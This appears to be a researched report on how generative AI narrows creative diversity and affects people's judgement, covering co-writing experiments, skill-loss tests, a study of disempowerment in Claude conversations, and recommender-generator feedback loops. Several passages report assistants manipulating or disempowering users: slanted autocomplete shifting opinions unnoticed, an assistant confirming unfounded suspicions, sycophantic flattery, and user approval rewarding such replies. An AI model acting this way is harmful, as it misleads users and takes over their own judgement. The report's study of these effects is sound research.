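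People who sought originality continued to consult the AI but copied less from it. In the camera trial, a typical participant took 67 per cent of the final text's three-word sequences from the AI when rewarded for originality, compared with 87 per cent when rewarded for quality. In the story trial, people who copied little wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. This does not prove that copying less would make a story more distinctive, because Jo and Raghavan didn't decide how much each person copied, and people with strong ideas of their own may have chosen to copy less.

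People with more experience of AI copied more and wrote less varied texts. This suggests that the problem may not fade as users become familiar with the tools, although the researchers did not assign experience at random.

The trials show that incentives matter, but creative markets don't always reward originality. If the songwriter's app favours songs that reach the chorus in the first ten seconds, she has a financial reason to make her songs more like other people's.

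### Which stage a person keeps

Li and colleagues studied where in the process a person makes the most difference. They divided the writing of a short story into a plan, a first draft and two rounds of comments and revision. A different person, or a separate run of the model GPT-4 Turbo, carried out each step and passed the result on. The experiment involved 333 writers, and 227 other people rated the 427 drafts and revisions for creativity.

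Stories from all-human chains had an average diversity of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for all-AI chains. But raters gave the AI stories a higher average creativity score, 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the human ones.

The researchers then gave one kind of task to people and left the rest to AI.

| Human task | People in each chain | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | 0.36 |
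| First draft | 1 | 0.28 |
| Comments | 2 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 2 | 0.40 |

Comments from people added little diversity, because the AI reviser mostly did not act on them. People added the most diversity when they revised the text themselves. They added almost as much when they wrote the plan, and the difference was not statistically significant. Human plans and human drafts at first added about the same amount of diversity, but later AI revisions removed more of it from the human drafts than from the texts based on human plans.

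Revision also had an advantage in this test because each chain included two human revisers but only one planner. Stories from the revision arrangement had the lowest average creativity rating of the four, at 4.54, but none of the differences in creativity were statistically significant. Li and colleagues recommend keeping people in the planning stage when both creativity and variety matter.

The study also suggests why human and AI revision differ. A language model classified the changes in the all-human and all-AI chains. Paraphrases made up 44 per cent of the AI's changes, whereas people more often cut characters and events or gave them new roles. In one chain, someone replaced an ending in which the heroine falls from a cliff with one in which another character catches her.

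Human revision can make stories more alike too. Diversity in the all-human chains fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the final version. In one chain, the request was for a story about an AI waking into consciousness, but a draft had drifted to a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned the scene into the AI's first experience of having a body, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Few readers would call this revision a loss, even though it made the story more like the others.

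These results suggest that the kind of control a person keeps matters. Someone who reads every AI draft and comments on it is using her judgement, but the final work may reflect little of it. The songwriter who rewrites a verse and cuts a bridge probably adds more variety than she would by telling the generator what she disliked. However, GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a newer one might follow comments more closely.

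### From one writer to a population

Even if AI makes each group of users' work more alike, its effect on a whole culture depends on how many people use it. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. Let x be the share of people who use AI, and pick two works at random. Both come from people without AI with probability (1 − x)², both from AI users with probability x², and one from each with probability 2x(1 − x). The expected distance between the two works is therefore

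D(x) = (1 − x)² × D₀ + x² × D₁ + 2x(1 − x) × D₀₁

D₀ is the diversity of work made without AI, D₁ is the diversity of work made with AI, and D₀₁ is the average distance between a work made without AI and one made with it. Suppose D₀ = 0.5, D₁ = 0.2 and D₀₁ = 0.45.

| Share of people using AI | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective diversity | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

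The first quarter of the population to adopt AI reduces diversity by about 0.04, and the last quarter by about 0.11. A small early fall could therefore precede a much larger one. Diversity can instead rise at first if AI-assisted work is very different from unaided work. With D₀₁ = 0.6, it rises to 0.52 when a quarter of people use AI, then falls to the same 0.20 when everyone does.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the formula to data on 4,400 short texts, which were either stories of three to five sentences or creative hypotheses about puzzling events, such as stars vanishing one by one from the night sky. People's explanations for the vanishing stars included an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud and energy-stealing aliens, while three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter.

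The researchers compared eleven ways of dividing the work. As adoption rose, diversity fell most steeply when people copied answers from a single model. More diversity remained when AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text than when those roles were reversed. At full adoption, people writing from AI ideas produced more varied hypotheses than people working without AI, and only slightly less varied stories. Li and colleagues, however, had found human plans especially valuable, so which stage people should keep may depend on the task and on how much AI editing follows.

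Using five models and a range of invented personalities, instead of a single model, also preserved more diversity in most arrangements. This is somewhat encouraging, given the Hivemind findings. But the test changed the models and the personalities together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether they could forecast diversity for an arrangement they had left out of the data. A formula that used only the adoption rate and the diversity of human work had an average error of 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.016 when the formula also included how varied the AI's output was, how much it differed from human work, and how strongly it influenced the joint result. A company could use such a forecast to compare designs before release, at least for tasks similar to those in the study.

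Most of these results come from mixing texts by people the researchers had told to use AI with texts by people working without it. Outside experiments, people choose whether to use AI, and those who accept help may differ from those who refuse it. So the researchers ran a smaller test on the hypothesis tasks, where 50 people for each kind of help could choose whether to use it. In the table, diversity without AI is set to 100 per cent.

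| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Diversity observed | Diversity predicted by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 84% | 83% |
| A draft to finish | 53% | 94% | 91% |
| Ideas only | 67% | 105% | 104% |

The predictions were close, so mixing seems a reasonable way to study adoption in tasks like these. More people accepted ideas than accepted finished answers, and the group's work did not become less varied. But someone in a hurry would have good reason to copy, because copying raised the average quality rating by 24 per cent and cut the time spent by 40 per cent. Taking ideas saved only 12 per cent of the time and slightly lowered the rating.

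## What reliance on AI does to people's own judgement

In the experiments on homogenised output, copying a finished answer from AI saved people time and improved their ratings. Those experiments measured the texts, whereas the fourth claim in the chain is that people would lose the skill, the habit or the alternatives they need to notice and correct a bad result. Reliance on AI could affect their judgement in four ways, each of which needs its own evidence.

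| Effect | How it might happen to the songwriter | What a researcher would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | She prefers the third draft but releases the first because the software ranks it top | She changes her choice after seeing the software's |
| Absorbed opinion | She comes to think that good songs open with the chorus, as the drafts do | Her views move towards the software's |
| Lost skill | She used to write bridges and no longer can | Her unaided work falls below her own earlier standard |
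| Missed learning | As a beginner, she uses a generator from the start and never learns to write a bridge | Her unaided work falls behind that of beginners who practised without AI |

If she switches the generator off, she stops deferring to it, but the other effects could remain.

### Deferring to a suggestion

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, cite evidence that people may accept an algorithm's advice even when the question is simple and the advice is clearly wrong. They add that algorithms tend to have more influence when a decision is difficult and the situation uncertain. People most need advice in such cases, but they are also least able to check it.

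*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports how often people deferred to a biased algorithm. Participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, saw the algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, and in 0.3 per cent of those where it agreed.

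People kept their own answer about two times out of three. Whether a person should defer more or less often depends on how often the software is right. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time, the software is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in 38 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), and the software is right in 24 of those 38, so never deferring would also be a mistake.

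It is hard to say whether people trust AI too much or too little in matters of taste, because there are no correct answers. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked people for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Some participants saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, a language model, and could use them freely. These participants' submissions scored nearly half a point lower than the model's ideas on a five-point originality scale. Yet they submitted only about five ideas per object, when they could have copied all seven. They may not have recognised the better ideas, or may have wanted to come up with their own. In a second experiment, on word puzzles with one correct answer, people who saw the model's answer solved more puzzles.

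This suggests that people are more sceptical of AI when there is no right answer. But in the trial of camera pitches described earlier, people rewarded for quality typically took most of their wording from the AI, even though writing a pitch also involves taste. Distrust of AI in matters of taste therefore varies, probably depending on whether people care about the result being theirs.

### Absorbing an opinion

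A person can reject most of a system's suggestions and still come to hold the views they express. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to suggest text arguing either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

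People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, they still wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. Haste explains part of the effect, because people who finished quickly followed the assistant's opinion more closely. But the assistant also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences.

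After the writing task, participants gave their own opinion in a survey. In the control group, 35 per cent said that social media is good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, and they were less likely to notice when they already agreed with them. Only 10 per cent thought the suggestions were unbalanced when they favoured the participant's own side, compared with 30 per cent when they favoured the opposite side.

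Jakesch and colleagues could not establish how the assistant changed people's minds. Its influence was present from the first sentence, whereas it should have grown as people wrote if the assistant had persuaded them with good arguments. They suggest that people may infer their opinions partly from what they find themselves writing. That can't be the only explanation, because reading alone can have a similar effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary above or among their search results moved towards its position on four public issues.

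The co-writing result has held up in larger tests. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the AI's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Most participants were again unaware of the bias, and telling them about it beforehand or afterwards did not reduce the shift.

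Other tests of warnings conflict. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels on a chatbot that flatters its users changed what people thought of it but not how much it influenced them. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning beforehand helped people resist a chatbot that was trying to change their views. People may find it easier to resist an argument in a conversation than an autocomplete suggestion in their own writing.

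The co-writing experiments used deliberately slanted assistants. They measured people's opinions on public issues soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the shift lasts or whether an assistant can change someone's taste. The closest evidence on taste is work cited by Jakesch and colleagues in which biased assistants affected what people wrote in film and restaurant reviews, but a person may write a more positive review without liking the film any better.

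### Losing a skill, or never learning it

To find out whether AI has weakened an ability, researchers have to test people without the AI. The table shows the results of five such experiments.

| Study | People | Use of AI | Delay before the unaided test | Result compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, unusual uses | 460 | Three rounds | One minute | Less original ideas after AI coaching; no significant difference after lists of AI ideas |
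| Kumar and colleagues, word puzzles | 640 | Three puzzles | One minute | Accuracy 10.6 percentage points lower after AI coaching |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone* | 61 | Five days | One day, then about a month | No less creative, but ideas more alike |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, first fractions test | 305 | 12 problems | None | 57% solved, against 74% (0.45 standard deviations lower) |
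| The same study, second fractions test | 585 | 11 problems | None | 71% solved, against 77% (0.20 lower) |

The study by Liu, Zhou and colleagues is the closest to ordinary creative work. Students thought up uses for objects and new features for products every day for a week. Half of them had ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth, and during that time their ideas were generally better than the control group's. On the seventh day nobody had it, and the advantage largely disappeared. But the students who had used ChatGPT did no worse than those who had spent the whole week working alone, and the same was true a month later. (The paper's text and one of its tables disagree on whether they were then slightly better at producing novel ideas.)

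This counts against the fear that a few days of AI use damage creativity, but it does not rule out a smaller loss. A study with about 30 people in each group is likely to detect a difference only if it is around 0.7 standard deviations or more, and the effects in the fractions tests were well below that.

The similarity did last. A month later, without AI, the ideas of the former ChatGPT users had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 in the control group. In the experiment on unusual uses, Kumar and colleagues also found that people who had received AI coaching kept producing similar ideas after the coaching stopped. The coach had offered everyone strategies based on the same brainstorming technique.

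The fractions tests were larger and used a newer model, GPT-5. Participants could ask it for answers until the last three problems, when they lost access to it without warning. In the first test, a design flaw caused part of the gap between the AI and control groups. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second test, they screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank by more than half. People who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group.

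Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, and the more diligent ones may have chosen hints, so the result doesn't show that hints are safe and answers harmful. Kumar and colleagues assigned people at random, and in their experiments coaching led to worse unaided work. The tasks differ too much for either result to settle the question.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The people who had asked for answers also skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, compared with 7 per cent for the control group, which suggests that some had stopped trying. They had also missed the practice that the control group got from working through the earlier problems. Both explanations are more relevant to whether people fail to learn than to whether they lose skills they already have.

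Relying on AI can keep people from learning a skill without eroding what they already know. Suppose a beginner who uses AI throughout a writing course scores 40 before it and 42 after, while classmates who practise alone rise from 40 to 55. She has gained 13 points less than they have. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from education. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which practising maths with GPT-4 left high-school students worse at working without it, although a version designed as a tutor did less harm. In a study by Fan and colleagues, learners who used ChatGPT improved their essays more than others did but gained no more knowledge.

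In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could eventually lose even abilities they think of as innate, such as critical thinking. This is a forecast, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test it. A widely reported brain-imaging study by Kosmyna and colleagues seems to support it, but Liu, Christian and colleagues list that study among those limited by small samples. Over four months, people who wrote with AI showed less brain engagement, remembered less of their work, and did worse than the control group after the AI was taken away. Brain activity would also be expected to fall when software does part of a task, so the drop is not in itself a sign of damage.

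### What users learn to check, and what they stop checking

People who use AI every day become better at some things. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, proposes that they adapt how they monitor their own work, putting more effort into what the tools reward and less into what they don't. She calls this selective metacognitive adaptation (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). Her account covers six abilities.

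| Ability | What it involves | Under routine AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Forming an intention | Deciding what the work should achieve before asking for anything | Often bypassed |
| Planning exploration | Looking at several directions before settling on one | Reduced |
| Modelling the partner | Predicting what the AI will do well or badly | Strengthened |
| Surface control | Steering the result through edits and new attempts | Strengthened |
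| Evaluating originality | Asking whether other people would produce much the same | Gets little support |
| Reflecting afterwards | Working out what to learn from the task | Often skipped |

This could explain why people are pleased with AI-assisted work that resembles everyone else's. The songwriter can hear whether a draft is well made, and if it isn't, the generator gives her a new version within seconds. But nothing on her screen prompts her to wonder what the generator gives other people. Her behaviour is a reasonable response to the tool, as it is for each user, and Mikeda does not regard it as laziness, but the result is worse for the culture as a whole.

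Mikeda presents the account as hypotheses to be tested, drawn mostly from studies of writing and of thinking up ideas. The evidence better supports the claim that AI tools don't exercise people's sense of originality than the claim that this sense gets worse. Liu, Zhou and colleagues asked participants each day to pick their own most creative idea. On most days, the people with ChatGPT were neither better nor worse at this than the control group.

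### What 1.5 million conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they choose to use an AI assistant, rather than how they behave in an experiment a researcher has designed. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. It takes three forms. In reality distortion, the assistant may mislead the user, for example by confirming an unfounded suspicion. In value judgement distortion, the user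 leaves a moral question to the assistant, such as whether she is a good person. In action distortion, she hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, such as what to write to a partner she is leaving.

One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives the following approximate rates.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
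|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

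Some of the clearest examples of delegation involve love letters. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait. Users appeared to send them almost or exactly word for word and came back for the next one. In another group of about 50 cases, people told Claude that they had sent such messages to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once because the words did not feel like theirs. Across all conversations, about 1 in 5,600 (0.018 per cent) showed signs that someone had actually acted against their own values in this way.

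The study's findings on trends and approval come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of these with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, but people may have started to trust Claude with more personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

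Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. Approval was below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. Approval therefore has a similar weakness to engagement, because it reflects how an exchange feels at the time. Developers use such ratings in training, so they could reward assistants for taking over users' judgement. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences, it neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged disempowering replies.

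The logs have serious limits as evidence. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell what happened next unless the user mentioned it, or whether the same person was becoming more dependent. They also could not tell what the user would have done without Claude. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter might otherwise have sent a worse one, or none. The automated ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of cases, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as mild would still fall within that margin. When severe cases are this rare, even a few false alarms per thousand conversations would far outnumber the real ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

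Anthropic's involvement also affects how far the findings can be trusted. Two of the four researchers work there, Claude rated its own conversations, and outsiders cannot examine the data, although the rating instructions are public. The other two researchers helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they had already argued that the danger is real. The findings are unflattering to Claude, which makes them somewhat more credible. But Anthropic also stresses in its summary that people give up their agency voluntarily, which places part of the responsibility on its customers.

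Creative arts made up about 14 per cent of conversations, and under 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential. That low share may be the most relevant figure for culture and a reassuring one, but the rating scheme covers delegated decisions of personal importance, so a user who accepts a whole song without reading the words might well not count.

### Calculators, cameras and generators

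Many people respond to worries about lost skill by pointing to older tools. Calculators made long division by hand unnecessary, and people used the time saved to think about which calculation to do. Cameras took over producing likenesses, and photographers made a new art of framing, timing and choosing among prints. On this view, someone who no longer writes her own verses can become a better judge of songs.

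Sharma and colleagues accept part of this reply. In their view, a person who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on it.

So it matters whether people learn to judge things partly by making them. The songwriter recognised a stale bridge because she had written and heard many bridges. If listening alone would have taught her that, she loses little by using a generator. But if she also needed the practice of writing, a beginner who leaves the writing to a generator may never develop the judgement that is supposed to replace the skill. None of the experiments above tested this, because none followed beginners for long enough to see how well they judged other people's work.

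Unlike a calculator, which only does the sum it is given, a generator offers the songwriter a choice of drafts and may also recommend one. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with. But they could evaluate only the ideas the assistant presented, and these influenced what they thought of next. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but it describes how someone can exercise judgement at every step and still be steered by the software.

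Suppose there are ten possible choruses for a song, each equally likely to be the songwriter's favourite, and a generator offers her four. Even with perfect taste, she has only a 40 per cent chance of getting her favourite. If she lets the software pick from the four, and it picks her favourite half the time when it is there, her chance falls to 20 per cent. Better judgement would make up for seeing only four choruses only if it led her to reject them all and ask for something else, or write the chorus herself.

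If a songwriter uses a generator, her judgement can move to a higher level only if she can imagine or find something the tool has not offered. Editors can do this when they choose among manuscripts they did not write, and nobody thinks they have given up their judgement. But their manuscripts come from many authors, and they have read widely beyond those submissions. The songwriter can do the same by listening to other people's records, though this helps her less if a recommender picks the records and the same generator wrote the songs on them.

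## What happens when AI makes, ranks and learns from the same content

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) write in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that AI is becoming "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture". When the same public supplies the data for both jobs, generating and selecting content can form a single feedback loop.

### How the loop closes

A recommender already learns from choices it has influenced, but it has to work with whatever songs people upload. Once a generator joins in, the supply of songs responds to the ranking as well. One round of the loop runs like this:

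1. The generator produces a batch of songs.
2. The ranker predicts which ones people will finish and puts those first.
3. People play, skip and like what they are shown.
4. The ranker retrains on the results. The generator learns from them too, because its developers tune it on songs that did well or because its next version trains on whatever is now popular.

A ranking system can influence what a generator makes even if the two have no technical connection. For example, a songwriter might ask her generator for early choruses because her app ranks songs that have them more highly. If later generators train on her releases, they will produce more early choruses without anyone asking for them.

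People can still exercise judgement at every step, but each opportunity can also disappear.

| Step | How a person can still judge | How the opportunity can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Write the brief, rewrite a draft or reject it | Software writes the brief and publishes the result |
| Ranking | Choose the criterion, or pick some songs by hand | The company tunes the criterion on engagement alone |
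| Responding | Skip, complain, look for something else | The song plays in the background, or an assistant chooses it |
| Learning | Decide what the next version trains on | The system retrains on whatever did well |

Pedreschi and colleagues point out that companies can retrain AI with little or no human oversight. The last of these opportunities, which ordinary users never see, may therefore be the easiest to lose.

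### Products that join making and choosing

OpenAI's Sora app was a prominent attempt at a feed made entirely by AI. Users typed a description, the app turned it into a short video, and other users scrolled through the results. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced the app on 30 September 2025. The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that goes to short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Meta's platforms.

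OpenAI's Sora app lasted about seven months. Downloads peaked at roughly 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February, according to Appfigures estimates in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026 and withdrew the app on 26 April. It gave no reason at first, but *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sora used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* suggests the closure may not be final.

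The fall in downloads is some evidence that people don't want feeds of AI videos, but downloads count new users and don't measure how long existing users watched. If cost was the main reason for the closure, cheaper video generation could bring such feeds back.

Meta launched a similar feed, Vibes, in the same month as Sora. *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) explains that users make videos from scratch or remix ones they find in the feed, and can post the results to Instagram and Facebook. Remixing lets successful clips directly influence the next batch. By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. Meta reported that people were generating three times as much content in its Meta AI app as a year earlier, but Social Media Today's *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App* objects that Vibes had not existed then,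 so some increase was inevitable.

Advertising has gone further, because one company can help make an advertisement, choose who sees it, measure the response and help revise it. On Meta's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that nine million small businesses were using at least one of the company's AI creative tools. He added that new tools help advertisers "translate performance data into their creative decisions" (TheWrap, *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*). Meta says that its advertising models and its use of AI to understand users contributed to an 8.3 per cent rise in clicks on Facebook advertisements and a 15.7 per cent rise in conversions, such as purchases. These are Meta's own figures, and they do not show whether advertisements are becoming more alike.

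Some products sound like part of the loop but aren't, because they use a new way of choosing content and don't make any for people to watch or hear. A playlist that an app "generates" from a written request usually arranges songs that already exist. "Generative recommenders" also have a misleading name. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) explains that they produce a sequence of codes that identifies an item in the catalogue, much as a language model produces words.

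### A toy model with two styles

A small calculation shows how a slight bias could build up in such a loop. The numbers are invented. Suppose a platform starts with equal amounts of two styles of song, A and B. People finish songs in style A a little more often, so the ranker promotes them and the generator makes more of them. Together, these responses multiply the odds of A (its share divided by B's share) by 1.1 in each round. After n rounds,

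share of A = 1.1ⁿ / (1 + 1.1ⁿ)

A's share is 72 per cent after 10 rounds and 92 per cent after 25. This can happen even when each system has only a weak bias. If the ranker and the generator each raised the odds by 5 per cent, together they would raise them by slightly more than 10 per cent.

Now suppose that a tenth of each round's songs is fresh work by people who ignore what is popular and split evenly between the two styles. If A's share is s at the start of a round, its share at the end is

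s′ = 0.9 × 1.1s / (1 + 0.1s) + 0.05

A's share still rises, but it settles near 68 per cent, where the fresh work cancels the loop's effect. With more fresh work, it settles closer to an even split.

| Fresh, evenly split work in each round | Share of A in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 59% |

Independent human input therefore stops the drift without removing the bias. Even a small amount keeps style B from disappearing, but B never regains half of the platform.

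The fresh work has to be independent, though, because people who copied the platform's current mix would slow A's rise without stopping it. So it matters whether AI use makes people's own ideas more alike. In one of the experiments on students, their ideas were still more alike a month later.

Removing the bias is not enough to undo its effects either. If engineers removed it after 25 rounds, A would stay at 92 per cent in a closed loop, because each round would reproduce the one before. If people then began to supply a tenth of the songs, split evenly, A would fall to about 64 per cent over the next ten rounds.

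Pedreschi and colleagues describe a more rigorous theoretical study that supports the same conclusion. In its model, a perfectly accurate recommender made users' interests degenerate quickly. Some randomness in their choices and a larger pool of items slowed the process.

Real culture differs from the toy model in ways that could weaken the drift. One is that people get bored. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, note that the mutual influence between individuals and their culture can stabilise that culture but can also set off rejection or revolution. AI can also add novelty. Han and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol was highly unconventional by human standards. A generator that produced new styles, and a ranker that gave them exposure, could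 partly fill the role that independent people have in the model.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a similar loop between people and language models in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. A model learns people's beliefs from data, repeats them to its users, and then learns from those users again. They describe lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives have dwindled or vanished. They expect it to happen to whole groups because today's language models mostly learn from all their users together. Tailoring a model to each user would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

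They begin with a mathematical model in which everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. It could be the share of listeners who would enjoy a neglected style of music if they heard it. In each round every person makes a noisy measurement of their own and also hears an estimate from an AI, which has combined the estimates of all its users. The person then takes a weighted average:

new estimate = (p × own estimate + λ₂q × AI's estimate) / (p + λ₂q)

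Here p is the precision of the person's own evidence, meaning how certain they can be from it alone, and q is the AI's stated precision. The person's trust in the AI is λ₂. When λ₂ is 1, they count the AI's stated precision in full, and when it is 0.1, they count a tenth of it. The AI combines its users' estimates in the same way, with a trust of λ₁ in each user.

People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it partly consists of what they told it. If each of n users becomes one unit more certain, the AI gains nλ₁ units of certainty and each user gets nλ₁λ₂ units back. This recycled certainty fades if nλ₁λ₂ is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. When it grows, new evidence, which arrives at a steady rate, comes too slowly to correct the errors in the early measurements, and they become permanent.

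Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is sure to settle on a wrong value when the product is above 1, and sure to find the right one otherwise. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1.

The proof is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any value other than the exact truth as wrong. If 100 people make reasonably good measurements in the first few rounds, the group could become far too certain of an answer that is nearly correct. The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking could counteract lock-in, as could abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people. They add that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so adding users doesn't automatically push the product above 1.

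Their second test replaced the equations with conversations between copies of a language model. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert authority, which summarised everyone's opinions and sent the summary back to them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In a 200-round run about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps and ended tightly bunched around 0.9.

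GPT-4.1 Nano played every part, so the convergence may partly reflect habits of that model that a varied human group would not share. Qiu and colleagues told the model how much to trust the authority, and they introduced no new facts about the topics during the discussion. They want future simulations to add new evidence, because a belief is locked in only if people keep it when the evidence turns against it.

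### The test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence outside the laboratory in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT on another website over about a year. Software extracted concepts from people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader ones nearer the trunk. Diversity is high if two concepts picked at random usually lie on distant branches. The main test used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

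If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence was more consistent with a second prediction, that the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a new version of a model replaces an old one, because the new version has learned from more recent human data. This happened at all three version changes with data, although one of the results depended on the measure of diversity used.

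They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the change did not just come from different people turning up. Diversity fell more after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure fell just short (p = 0.07).

Several other explanations remain possible:

- A new version may be better at some tasks, which would lead people to use it for those tasks more often, even if it had learned nothing from earlier users.
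- People may divide their work between an expensive model and a cheap one. Qiu and colleagues think this could explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- Something else may have changed at about the same time. The method looks for sudden bends in a trend, and it can mistake an unrelated event for an effect of the new version.

Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity fell, and they call the evidence preliminary. They measured a narrower range of topics in people's requests to a chatbot. That doesn't establish that people's beliefs have narrowed, let alone become hard to change, as the researchers fear.

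Pedreschi and colleagues argue that to observe a full loop in a deployed system, researchers would also need to know how the company retrained it on people's reactions. WildChat does not record this. Outside researchers therefore mostly rely on simulations for the full loop and on field data for its separate parts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials with their own chatbots, and that outsiders could use a browser extension to alter what a chatbot says to volunteers.

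### Training models on the output of models

A loop can also damage the models themselves. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in generative models' performance as later generations train on more and more AI-generated data. Collapse can result from chance alone, without a ranker or any change in people's taste.

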